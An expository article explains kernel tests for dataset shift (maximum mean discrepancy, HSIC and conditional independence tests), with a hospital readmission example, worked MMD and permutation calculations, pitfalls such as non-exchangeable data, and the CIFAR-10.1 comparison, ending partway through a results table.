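# Kernel two-sample and conditional independence tests (MMD and KCI) for detecting shifts in machine-learning data

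## Data shifts, statistical tests and kernels

Kernel two-sample tests and kernel conditional independence tests are statistical procedures for deciding whether two datasets follow the same distribution and, if not, how they differ. Machine-learning practitioners use them to check whether the data a model receives in use still resemble its training data. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two whole distributions. The kernel conditional independence test (KCI) checks whether a difference remains after adjusting for other variables.

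*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies a typical case, a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. The model learned from the records of an academic hospital and was then transferred to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The source dataset has 7,468 records from the academic hospital, and the target dataset has 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, each with 27 features. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1% on average from source to target.

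### Covariate shift and outcome shift

Write X for a patient's recorded features and Y for the outcome, readmitted or not. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into a product:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

The first factor describes which patients a hospital treats, and the second describes how often patients with given features come back. If the safety-net hospital sees more people who rely on its emergency department, but people with identical records return at the same rate in both places, then only P(X) has changed, which is a covariate shift. If the two hospitals' patients have similar records but the safety-net hospital's patients return more often because follow-up care is harder to get, then P(Y|X) has changed, which is an outcome shift. Singh and colleagues describe the move from source to target as two steps: first the patients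 change while the relation between features and outcome stays the same, and then that relation changes.

Outcome shift is also called concept shift or concept drift, depending on the field. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal et al., 2026) gives the common division into "real" drift, where P(Y|X) changes, and "virtual" drift, where only P(X) changes. The paper also points out that most definitions count any change in P(X,Y) as drift, without specifying which part of the distribution changed.

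In an invented example with a single feature, 30% of the source hospital's patients are frequent emergency visitors, and 30% of those patients are readmitted, compared with 10% of the others. The overall readmission rate is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 16%. The table compares this hospital with three possible targets.

| | Source | Covariate shift only | Outcome shift only | Label shift only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
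| Frequent visitors among all patients | 30% | 60% | 30% | 35% |
| Readmitted, among frequent visitors | 30% | 30% | 40% | 51% |
| Readmitted, among other patients | 10% | 10% | 10% | 22% |
| Readmitted, among all patients | 16% | 22% | 19% | 32% |
| Frequent visitors among the readmitted | 56% | 82% | 63% | 56% |
| Frequent visitors among the rest | 25% | 54% | 22% | 25% |

The last column comes from a second way of splitting the joint distribution, P(X,Y) = P(Y) · P(X|Y). Label shift means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a disease whose rate differs between hospitals although its symptoms are the same. In the table, the readmission rate doubles, but the profiles of patients who return and patients who don't are unchanged. Under the first factorisation, that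 column contains a small covariate shift and a large outcome shift. A test for outcome shift would therefore be correct to detect one, even though a higher P(Y) is the simplest description of the change.

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) express this overlap as an identity in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*. They measure each change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The divergence for P(X,Y) equals the divergence for P(X) plus an average divergence for P(Y|X). It also equals the divergence for P(Y) plus an average divergence for P(X|Y). In the covariate-shift column, the total is 0.192. All of it comes from P(X) in the first split, while in the second, 0.012 comes from P(Y) and 0.180 from P(X|Y).

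Different kinds of shift need different remedies. Under covariate shift, a developer can retrain on the source data, giving more weight to the kinds of patient common in the target. Under label shift, correcting the predicted probabilities with Bayes' theorem can be enough. Neither remedy corrects a general change in P(Y|X). Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input distributions differ and try reweighting, but it helps little because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. Butler and colleagues also judge that shifts in several components at once are more common than not in healthcare, so the table's columns for pure shifts are idealisations.

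The size of an accuracy loss also does not identify its source. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) describes a readmission model whose accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on heart-failure patients, and an insurance model whose accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana. The losses are nearly equal, but the first came mainly from covariate shift and the second mainly from outcome shift.

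### The domain indicator

Both questions about shift can be restated as questions about dependence. If we pool the two datasets and add a column D, the domain indicator, that is 0 for source records and 1 for target records, two equivalences hold.

- There is no shift of any kind if and only if (X,Y) is independent of D.
- There is no outcome shift if and only if Y is independent of D given X.

The first is close to a restatement, since independence from D means that (X,Y) has the same distribution in the source (D = 0) and the target (D = 1). *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) proves a version with a timestamp in place of D, where drift occurs exactly when data and time are dependent. In *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025), "time" can also stand for a location or a computing node, which covers the case of two hospitals.

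The second equivalence applies the same reasoning separately at each value of X. In the covariate-shift column, 22% of patients return at the target hospital and 16% at the source, so Y and D are dependent, and knowing that a patient returned gives some evidence about which hospital they visited. Among frequent visitors, however, 30% return at both hospitals, so the outcome gives no evidence about the hospital once we know the patient is a frequent visitor. Given X, Y is independent of D, and there is no outcome shift. Boeken and Mooij (2020), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Conditional Two-sample Test*, used this equivalence to compare data from two experimental contexts, and Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, build one of their two methods on it. The independence statements combine in the same way as the factors, so (X,Y) is independent of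 D exactly when X is independent of D and Y is independent of D given X.

MMD tests the first statement, and KCI can test the second if two conditions hold. First, the hospitals must treat overlapping kinds of patient, because P(Y|X) can't be compared at values of X that occur in only one dataset. Second, D must behave like a random variable. In practice, the analyst often fixes the number of records from each hospital in advance, and Lee and colleagues work to close this gap.

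### Hypothesis testing

An analyst has only samples from the two distributions, and even samples from the same distribution almost always differ a little. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. It starts from a null hypothesis, here that there is no shift, and computes a test statistic, a number that tends to grow with the difference between the samples. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

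The p-value, which puts the statistic on a common scale, is the probability of a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. When the null hypothesis is that nothing has shifted, an analyst can estimate the p-value by repeatedly shuffling the values of D among the pooled records, which breaks any link between record and hospital, and recomputing the statistic after each shuffle. Maia Polo and colleagues count the shuffles whose statistic matches or exceeds the observed one, add one, and divide by one more than the total number of shuffles. If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the observed value, the p-value is 13/1000, or 0.013.

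A test makes a Type I error, or false alarm, when it rejects although there is no shift. The analyst chooses the level, often 0.05, beforehand. It is an upper limit on the probability of a Type I error, and the test rejects when the p-value is at or below it. The limit applies to each test separately, so a hospital that ran a 5% test on fresh data every day should expect up to about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. A Type II error, or miss, is a failure to reject when there is a shift, and power is the probability of avoiding this error for a particular shift. A test is consistent if, as the samples grow without limit, it keeps its level while its power against any fixed shift approaches one.

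These tests do not limit the probability of missing a shift at a given sample size, so a failure to reject does not show that there is no shift. For example, an ordinary comparison of two proportions at the 5% level would detect the difference between the readmission rates of 16% and 22% in the table about one time in five with 100 patients from each hospital, and about 93% of the time with 1,000 from each. An analyst with the smaller samples could easily conclude that the hospitals were alike. Boeken and Mooij note that p-values, unlike the Bayes factors they use instead, do not reflect evidence in favour of the null hypothesis.

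### Kernels and bandwidth

With one yes-or-no variable, a comparison of proportions is enough. With 27 features, or an image, the statistic needs some notion of which records resemble each other, and a kernel supplies it. A kernel k(x,x′) takes two data points and returns a number that measures their similarity. It must be symmetric and satisfy a positivity condition: for any finite set of points x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ,

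Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ,xⱼ) ≥ 0.

The condition gives the similarity score a geometric meaning. A symmetric function k satisfies it exactly when there is a map φ from data points to vectors, possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that k(x,x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) (Schrab, 2025, *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*). The double sum is then the squared length of a weighted sum of these vectors, so it cannot be negative. MMD averages the vectors φ(x) within each dataset and measures the distance between the two averages.

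The Gaussian kernel is the usual choice for numerical data:

k(x,x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between x and x′, and σ is the bandwidth, the distance over which the kernel treats points as similar. Identical points score 1. With σ = 1, two patients at distance 0.5 score 0.88, two at distance 1 score 0.61, and two at distance 3 score 0.01. The distance depends on units, so an analyst who leaves age in years and emergency visits as a raw count gives a one-year gap the same weight as one visit. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) includes the factor 2 in the kernel's denominator and Schrab leaves it out, so a bandwidth of 1 in the formula above corresponds to about 1.41 in Schrab's.

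As the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the similarity of any two distinct points goes to 0, and as the bandwidth grows, every similarity goes to 1. In both cases the kernel stops distinguishing within-hospital pairs from between-hospital pairs, and the test loses power.

*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) reports how strongly the bandwidth can affect a test's power. The task was a variant of two-sample testing in which a rejection means that two distributions differ by more than a stated tolerance. The data were two-dimensional Gaussian samples of 150 points. With the median heuristic, a common default that uses a typical distance between data points as the bandwidth, an MMD test at the 5% level had a power of 0.33. The power was 0.90 at three tenths of that bandwidth and 0.04 at twice that bandwidth. The pair of distributions did not change between these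 tests, so a non-rejection can be due to a poor bandwidth as well as to an absence of shift. Trying several bandwidths and keeping the smallest p-value raises the rate of false alarms unless the threshold accounts for the search.

### What "nonparametric" means

MMD and KCI are nonparametric tests, so they do not assume that the data follow a normal distribution or any other family with a fixed set of parameters. A test that compares only averages will miss a change in spread alone, however much data it has. An MMD test with a Gaussian kernel is consistent, meaning that its probability of detecting any fixed difference between two distributions approaches 1 as the samples grow.

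That guarantee applies in the limit of large samples. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses a short construction to show why no test can offer the same guarantee at a fixed sample size. Suppose the analyst has m observations from each distribution. Take any smooth distribution p, draw m² points from it, and let q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. q is very different from p because it can only produce values from a finite list. But m draws from q will all be distinct more than 60% of the time, and in that case they are a genuine sample from p, so no statistic computed from them can reveal the difference.

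High dimension is a more common obstacle. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) analyses two Gaussian distributions whose means lie a fixed distance apart. As the number of dimensions d grows, the squared MMD between them shrinks roughly as 1/d with a well-scaled bandwidth, and exponentially fast if the bandwidth is too small. Going from 27 features to 768, a common size for text vectors, would cut it by a factor of about 28 in the better case. However, Gretton and colleagues report a Gaussian experiment in which performance improved with dimension, so the effect of dimension probably depends on whether the added features contribute to the difference between the distributions.

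The limits are even stricter for detecting outcome shift, a change in P(Y|X). Lee and colleagues prove that when X is continuous, a test whose false positive rate is at most α for every pair of distributions without an outcome shift has power at most α against any pair with one. Any useful test for outcome shift therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the outcome varies smoothly with the features.

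## How the maximum mean discrepancy test works

The MMD test uses source points s₁, …, sₘ from a distribution P and target points t₁, …, tₙ from a distribution Q to check whether P and Q are the same. A point can be a patient's features, an outcome or a whole record, because the test uses the data only through the kernel.

### The largest difference in means

Two hospitals can have patients of the same average age when one treats mostly people around 50 and the other treats children and the very old. A comparison of average ages misses this difference, but a comparison of the averages of (age − 50)² finds it. The analyst rarely knows in advance which function of the data to average, so Gretton and colleagues search a whole class F of functions for the one whose averages differ most:

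MMD(P,Q) = max over f in F of [ E f(s) − E f(t) ]

Here E f(s) is the average of f over the source distribution and E f(t) its average over the target distribution.

The function class F must be large enough to detect differences between P and Q, but small enough for MMD to be useful on finite samples. If F contained every bounded continuous function, MMD would be zero only when P and Q were identical. But its estimate from samples would be useless, because some continuous function equals 1 at every source point and −1 at every target point even when P and Q are the same. If F contained only linear functions, MMD would compare only the means of P and Q.

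Gretton and colleagues build F from the kernel. Each function in F is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(z) = c₁k(z₁,z) + … + cᵣk(zᵣ,z), or a limit of such sums. The size of f is the square root of Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(zᵢ,zⱼ), and the positivity condition ensures that this double sum is never negative. F contains the functions of size at most 1. This limit on size restricts how abruptly they can change. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 between two points 3 apart has a size of at least 1.42. If the points are 0.1 apart, its size is at least 20, so after scaling down to size 1 it takes values of at most about ±0.05 there and adds little to the difference in means.

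With other function classes, the same definition gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, and the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.

The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to a scaling factor it is

f*(z) = E k(s,z) − E k(t,z),

the average similarity of z to the source minus its average similarity to the target. It is positive where source points are relatively common and negative where target points are, so a plot of it shows where the two distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution that share a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With the Gaussian as P, the witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, and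 positive in between.

### The distance between mean embeddings

The kernel's feature map φ turns each point into a vector, and for every f in F the value f(z) is the inner product ⟨f, φ(z)⟩. Because averaging is linear, E f(s) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P = E φ(s) is the mean embedding of P. The difference in averages is therefore ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among vectors f of length at most 1, this inner product is largest when f points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q, and its value is then the length of that vector:

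MMD(P,Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖

So the largest difference in means over F is also the distance between two points, one for each distribution. Squaring the distance and multiplying out gives ⟨μ_P,μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q,μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P,μ_Q⟩. Each inner product of averages is an average of inner products, and ⟨φ(z),φ(z′)⟩ = k(z,z′), so the feature vectors drop out:

MMD²(P,Q) = E k(s,s′) + E k(t,t′) − 2 E k(s,t)

Here s and s′ are independent draws from P, and t and t′ are independent draws from Q. The three terms are the average similarity within the source, the average similarity within the target, and twice the average similarity between them. An analyst can compute all three without writing down φ, which has infinitely many coordinates for a Gaussian kernel.

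Replacing each expectation by an average over the sample gives the unbiased estimator:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(sᵢ,sⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(tᵢ,tⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(sᵢ,tⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. A point always has similarity 1 to itself under a Gaussian kernel, so including those pairs would inflate the within-sample averages. Leaving them out makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, but it can be negative when the true MMD is zero or small. The biased version includes them and is never negative.

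### A worked example

In this example, the source points are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the target points are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the kernel is k(x,x′) = exp(−(x−x′)²/2). The kernel depends only on the distance between two points, so the calculation reduces to counting pairs at each distance.

| Distance | Kernel value | Pairs within source | Pairs within target | Pairs between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60653 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
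| 2 | 0.13534 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.01111 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.00034 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.00000002 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | below 0.0000000001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of pairs | | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Sum of kernel values | | 2.10137 | 2.10137 | 0.91188 |
| Average | | 0.35023 | 0.35023 | 0.05699 |

The estimate is 0.35023 + 0.35023 − 2 × 0.05699, or about 0.586.

The witness function takes the values 0.438, 0.584, 0.550 and 0.250 at the source points 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the same values in reverse order with a minus sign at the target points 4 to 7. It crosses zero at 3.5, halfway between the samples. Its average over the source minus its average over the target is 0.911, which is the biased estimate of MMD². The unbiased estimate is 0.586. The difference comes entirely from pairing each point with itself, which has a large effect with four points per sample but a very small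 one with thousands.

The estimate of 0.586 can't be interpreted on its own. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies MMD² by the same constant, so a larger value under another kernel doesn't necessarily mean a larger shift. To judge the estimate, an analyst has to know how large it tends to be when there is no shift.

### Characteristic kernels

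A distance of zero between mean embeddings proves that two distributions are equal only if the kernel is characteristic, meaning that it maps different distributions to different points.

The kernel k(z,z′) = zz′ is not characteristic. Its feature map is φ(z) = z, so the mean embedding is the ordinary mean, and the MMD is zero between a distribution that takes the values −1 and 1 equally often and one that takes −2 and 2 equally often. The kernel (1 + zz′)² expands to 1 + 2zz′ + z²z′², so its squared MMD is twice the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in the averages of z². This kernel distinguishes those two distributions, but its MMD is zero between the Gaussian and Laplace distributions above because they have the same mean and variance.

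The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Gretton and colleagues give a short proof for data in a closed and bounded region, where functions built from the Gaussian kernel can come within any small distance ε of any continuous function. If MMD is zero, every kernel function has the same average under P as under Q, so the averages of any continuous function differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, those averages are equal. Two distributions that agree on the average of every bounded continuous function are the same distribution. Other researchers have extended the result to all of d-dimensional space. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (2026) notes that MMD with a characteristic kernel is a true metric on distributions.

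This property concerns the distributions themselves and does not determine how many samples a test needs. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, remark that a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels detects shifts reasonably well in simple, aligned images of digits, but would need huge samples to detect a change of subject matter in natural photographs. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, consider MMD suitable for smooth differences but prone to missing subtle or localised ones, such as a small cluster of unusual points. The property also applies only to the kernel's inputs. If a representation turns two different collections of images into vectors with the same distribution, their MMD is zero under every kernel on those vectors.

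### How the estimate behaves with and without a shift

For two samples of n points each, and an estimator that leaves out only the n terms k(sᵢ,tᵢ), Wei and colleagues give a compact formula for the variance. Let δ = μ_P − μ_Q, and let C_P and C_Q be the covariances of the feature vectors under each distribution. Then

Var = (4/n) ⟨δ, (C_P + C_Q)δ⟩ + [2/(n(n−1))] ‖C_P + C_Q‖²

Without a shift, δ is zero and the first term vanishes, so the variance is of order 1/n² and the estimate fluctuates around zero by an amount of order 1/n. With a shift, the first term normally dominates, and the estimate fluctuates around the true MMD² by an amount of order 1/√n. If n grows from 100 to 10,000, the fluctuations shrink about a hundredfold without a shift and about tenfold with one.

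The test's threshold must sit just above the fluctuations that occur without a shift, so it falls towards zero at the rate 1/n as the sample grows. Under a fixed shift, the true MMD² does not change with sample size and the estimate converges to it, so the test's power approaches 1. Gretton and colleagues also show that the smallest MMD a test can detect shrinks like one over the square root of the total sample size, so detecting an MMD half as large takes about four times as much data.

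The shape of the estimate's distribution also depends on whether there is a shift. With a shift, the estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Without one, the distribution of n times the estimate approaches that of 2 Σ λₗ(Zₗ² − 1), where the Zₗ are independent standard normal variables and the weights λₗ depend on the kernel and on P. This limiting distribution has mean zero and a long right tail. Gretton and colleagues simulated both cases 2,000 times. With 50 points from each of two identical Gaussians, the estimates clustered around zero, with a tail extending towards 0.1. With 100 points from each of two Laplace distributions that differed in spread, the estimates had a roughly bell-shaped distribution between about 0.05 and 0.4.

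The 1/√n rate has exceptions. Wei and colleagues construct a case where the first term of the variance is zero even though the distributions differ, a possibility that several earlier papers had informally ruled out. They also prove that this cannot happen in common settings, such as a Gaussian kernel with two overlapping distributions.

Unequal sample sizes are normal in monitoring, where a developer has years of source data and a few weeks of target data. The size of the smaller sample then determines how fast the estimate converges. By the limit theorem of Wei and colleagues, if the two samples start at equal size and there is no shift, adding any number of source points while the target sample stays fixed at most halves the spread of the estimate. A hospital with 100 target patients gains some precision from a larger archive, but soon needs more target patients to improve further.

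### The permutation test

The null distribution depends on P through the weights λₗ, so the threshold can't be looked up in a standard table. Gretton and colleagues derived one threshold that holds for every P. With a kernel that never exceeds 1, m points in each sample and a level of 5%, their test rejects when the biased estimate of MMD exceeds √(2/m) × 3.45. This threshold is very conservative. With a Gaussian kernel, the biased estimate can't exceed √2, so the test can never reject with fewer than 12 points per sample. In the example above, the biased MMD is 0.955 and the threshold is 2.44. Gretton and colleagues therefore preferred thresholds that adapt to the data, and according to Wei and colleagues, permutation is now the usual way to set them.

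The permutation test shuffles the labels "source" and "target" among the pooled points, keeping m source labels and n target labels. The p-value is the share of labellings, including the original, whose MMD estimate is at least as large as the original estimate.

The example's eight points can be split into two groups of four in C(8,4) = 70 ways, few enough to examine all of them. Let T be the sum of the kernel values over all 28 pairs, which is 5.115 for every split, and let B be the sum over the 16 pairs that a split separates. The within-group sums add up to T − B, so the estimate is (T − B)/6 − 2B/16 = T/6 − 7B/24. Only B depends on the split, so the smallest B gives the largest estimate.

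Neighbouring points, such as 3 and 4, add 0.607 to B when a split separates them. The real split separates one such pair, and its B is 0.912. Swapping the names of the two groups leaves B unchanged. Every other split separates at least two neighbouring pairs, so its B is at least 1.21. So 2 of the 70 splits reach the real split's estimate of 0.586, and the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The next most extreme splits, such as {1,2,3,4} against {0,5,6,7}, give an estimate of 0.367. The alternating split {0,2,4,6} against {1,3,5,7} gives −0.402, and the average over all 70 is exactly zero.

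The test rejects at the 5% level, but the samples are barely large enough to make that possible. With three points per sample there are 20 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, so the test could not reject however large the shift. With 20 points per sample there are about 138 billion splits, so the analyst uses a random selection of them.

If there is no shift and all the points are independent draws from one distribution, then given the eight values, each of the 70 ways of labelling them is equally likely. The real statistic is therefore a random pick from the 70 statistics, and the probability that it ranks among the top 5% is at most 5%, so the test keeps its level. The argument needs only that the points are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. It does not require a large sample, and D need not be random because the argument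 takes the number of points from each source as given. A poorly chosen kernel reduces power but causes no extra false alarms. Ribero and colleagues make the same point about any statistic used in place of MMD.

The test must count the real labelling along with the random ones, as *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) states. Suppose an analyst draws 20 random relabellings, divides the number that match or exceed the real statistic by 20, and rejects when the result is at most 0.05. The test then rejects whenever the real statistic ranks first or second among 21, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, when there is no shift. Counting the real labelling in both numerator and denominator lowers this rate to 1 in 21. Because p-values come in steps, the false alarm rate is usually a little below the level. Wei and colleagues use a variant whose false alarm rate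 equals the level exactly.

Permuting the labels requires no new kernel evaluations, because it changes only which pairs count as within a sample and which as between samples. Most of the computation is in the first pass over all pairs. The two-hospital readmission study has 13,983 records and therefore about 98 million pairs, which is manageable. For much larger datasets, there are approximations such as the one in *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025).

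### What breaks exchangeability

**Dependence over time.** Suppose the eight values are consecutive hourly readings from a slowly varying sensor. Neighbouring readings are alike, so the first four will often differ from the last four even when the sensor and its surroundings are behaving normally. The 70 splits are then not equally likely, and a p-value of 0.029 is not valid evidence of a shift. Shuffling removes the correlation between neighbours, so the shuffled samples resemble each other more than two real stretches of time would. The effect can be large. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation decays at the same rate over longer gaps, the mean of 1,000 readings varies about as much as the mean of 53 independent ones. Thinning the series, or shuffling long blocks instead of single readings, reduces the problem.

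A hospital dataset often has several records from the same patient. Panda, Shen and colleagues (2019) simulated this situation in *Nonpar MANOVA via Independence Testing*. They drew 100 centres from each of two distributions and generated two nearby points around each centre, giving 400 points but only 200 independent units. When the two distributions were identical, an ordinary permutation test rejected more often than its level allowed. In a plain comparison of two means, pairs of records this similar would raise a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to about 16%.

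Panda and colleagues restored the test's intended false-positive rate by restricting the permutations. If each patient appears in only one dataset, the analyst moves all of a patient's records together. If the same patients appear in both, the analyst swaps labels only within a patient. The restriction mattered in their comparison of brain scans from 28 experienced meditators and 47 novices, each scanned in three states, because similarity between scans of the same person dominated the data.

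A developer might train a neural network on the source data, use its internal vectors as the representation, and then compare the training records with new target records. Because the network was fitted to the training records, it may represent them differently from fresh records even if both come from the same distribution. The permutation test could then correctly detect this difference, which the developer would mistake for a shift. Comparing the target with source records kept out of training avoids this problem.

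A similar problem arises when an analyst tunes a kernel or representation to separate the two samples and then tests on the same points, because flexible enough tuning will find some accidental difference. Wei and colleagues avoid this by choosing the kernel on one part of the data and running the test on another. Choices that ignore the sample labels don't need this split because they are the same for every relabelling. For example, the permutation test remains valid if the analyst sets the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample.

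The choice of samples can also depend on the data. In *Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection*, Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues (2026) consider a series in which an algorithm estimates when a change occurred and an analyst then compares the data before and after that time. Because the algorithm picked a time at which the two sides looked different, a standard two-sample test no longer controls its false alarm rate. One of their remedies is again to split the data, using one part to locate the change and the other to run the test. They also discard the observations closest to the estimated change, because it is unclear which side of the true change they fall on.

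### A test of independence from D

Shuffling labels is also the standard way to test whether two variables are independent. The two tests are the same here because a shift in z means that z depends on the domain indicator D. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a common kernel measure of dependence, is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of z and D and the distribution the pair would have if they were independent.

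Suppose a kernel on pairs of a point and its label equals k(z,z′) when the two labels agree and 0 when they differ. The mean embedding then has a source part and a target part. Let π be the fraction of points from the target.

- In the real distribution, the source part is (1−π)μ_P and the target part is πμ_Q.
- Under independence, both parts use the pooled embedding μ̄ = (1−π)μ_P + πμ_Q, so they are (1−π)μ̄ and πμ̄.
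- The source parts differ by π(1−π)(μ_P − μ_Q), and the target parts by the same vector with the opposite sign.

Adding the two squared lengths gives

HSIC = 2π²(1−π)² MMD²(P,Q)

In the example π is one half, so HSIC is one eighth of MMD². This factor depends only on the sample sizes, which stay the same when the labels are permuted, so both statistics rank the relabellings in the same order. Panda and colleagues prove that the two tests have the same permutation p-value.

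HSIC also covers cases that a two-sample statistic does not cover directly. D can have more than two values, such as one for each of several hospitals. *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Lopez, Regier and colleagues, 2018) proves that HSIC is then a weighted sum of the squared MMDs between pairs of hospitals. D can also be continuous. In a study of face photographs, Lopez and colleagues used the exact direction of the light, whereas earlier work had sorted the directions into groups before applying MMD. An analyst could similarly use the date of each record instead of choosing an arbitrary cutoff between "before" and "after". Conversely, *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* turns an independence test into a two-sample test that compares real pairs with shuffled ones.

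### Testing X, Y or the pair

The kind of shift the test can detect depends on which variables the analyst includes in each data point. A test on X alone checks for covariate shift, a test on Y alone checks for a change in the overall distribution of outcomes, and a test on the pair (X, Y) checks for a shift of any kind.

The invented readmission example, with one yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no outcome, illustrates the difference. Gretton and colleagues note that for categorical data, with a kernel equal to 1 when two points are identical and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the category probabilities. The table gives the true MMD² between the source hospital and four possible targets. In the last target, which is new, the mix of patients stays the same, but the readmission rate rises from 30% to 37% among frequent visitors and falls from 10% to 7% among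 the others, so the overall rate stays at 16%.

| Change at the target hospital | MMD² on X | MMD² on Y | MMD² on (X,Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift only | 0.18 | 0.0072 | 0.126 |
| Outcome shift only | 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Label shift only | 0.005 | 0.0512 | 0.029 |
| Outcome shift that cancels out overall | 0 | 0 | 0.0018 |

The columns use different kernels, so the useful distinction is whether each value is zero. The test on Y responds to a pure covariate shift because that shift raises the overall readmission rate. Separate tests on X and Y both miss the outcome shift in the last row because only the relationship between X and Y changes. The MMD² for the pair is positive in all four rows, so a test on the pair can't tell them apart. The same is true of the pair (ℓ,X), which some analysts use to look for outcome shift by replacing the outcome with the model's loss ℓ.

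*A Statistical Test for Joint Distributions Equivalence* (Solera and Palazzi, 2016) proposes applying MMD to features X and outcomes Y jointly to test for any kind of dataset shift. The method multiplies a kernel on X by a kernel on Y, so two records count as similar only if both their features and their outcomes are similar. In the experiment, X and Y were the vertical and horizontal profiles of handwritten threes, with 1,000 images per sample, and the statistic rose past the threshold as one set of images was rotated. Solera and Palazzi derived the threshold as if X and Y were independent, which they acknowledge is a limitation. A permutation test avoids that assumption, provided the analyst keeps each outcome with its features when shuffling records between the samples.

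*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that a product of two kernels can detect every dependence between X and Y and still fail to separate some pairs of joint distributions. The counterexample uses a kernel on X built from distances to a reference point x₀, which gives x₀ zero similarity to every point, including itself. If every record in both datasets has X = x₀, all the products are zero, so the test can't detect any difference in Y. A product of two Gaussian kernels does not have this weakness.

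A rejection for (X,Y) but not for X doesn't establish that P(Y|X) has changed, because the test on X may have missed a covariate shift. The two tests use different kernels and have different power. In the first row of the table, Y shifts along with X, so the test on the pair can detect the covariate shift even when the test on X does not. To find out whether P(Y|X) has changed, a test has to compare outcomes among patients with similar features.

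## Is CIFAR-10.1 drawn from the same distribution as CIFAR-10?

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train image classifiers on 50,000 of them and measure accuracy on the other 10,000. They have compared model designs on the same test images for years, so the designs they kept may do better on those images than they would on new ones. To check this, Recht and colleagues collected about 2,000 new photographs in 2019. They followed the original selection process as closely as they could, so the new set, CIFAR-10.1, should have been a second sample from the same distribution, but existing classifiers did substantially worse on it.

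*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the drop in accuracy as surprisingly consistent across models, which makes overfitting to the old test set an unlikely cause. The main alternative is that the two sets of images differ in distribution. Recht and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the sets apart and found no significant difference. That result is evidence against a shift only if the test had enough power to detect one.

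The drop in accuracy suggests that the joint distribution of images and labels, P(X,Y), changed, provided that years of tuning have not inflated scores on the old test set. Liu and colleagues tested whether the distribution of the images alone, P(X), had changed.

### The 2020 experiment

Liu and colleagues compared six tests at the 5% level. They used 1,000 images from each dataset to learn what each test needed, such as a kernel's bandwidth or a classifier, and ran the test on 1,031 other images from each. They repeated this procedure ten times, with 100 test runs each time, and counted how often each test rejected the hypothesis that the two datasets have the same distribution.

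| Test | Rejection rate |
|---|---|
| MMD with a learned deep kernel | 74.4% |
| Mean embeddings compared at a few optimised points | 58.8% |
| Classifier, difference in average score | 52.9% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 45.2% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel and an optimised bandwidth | 31.6% |
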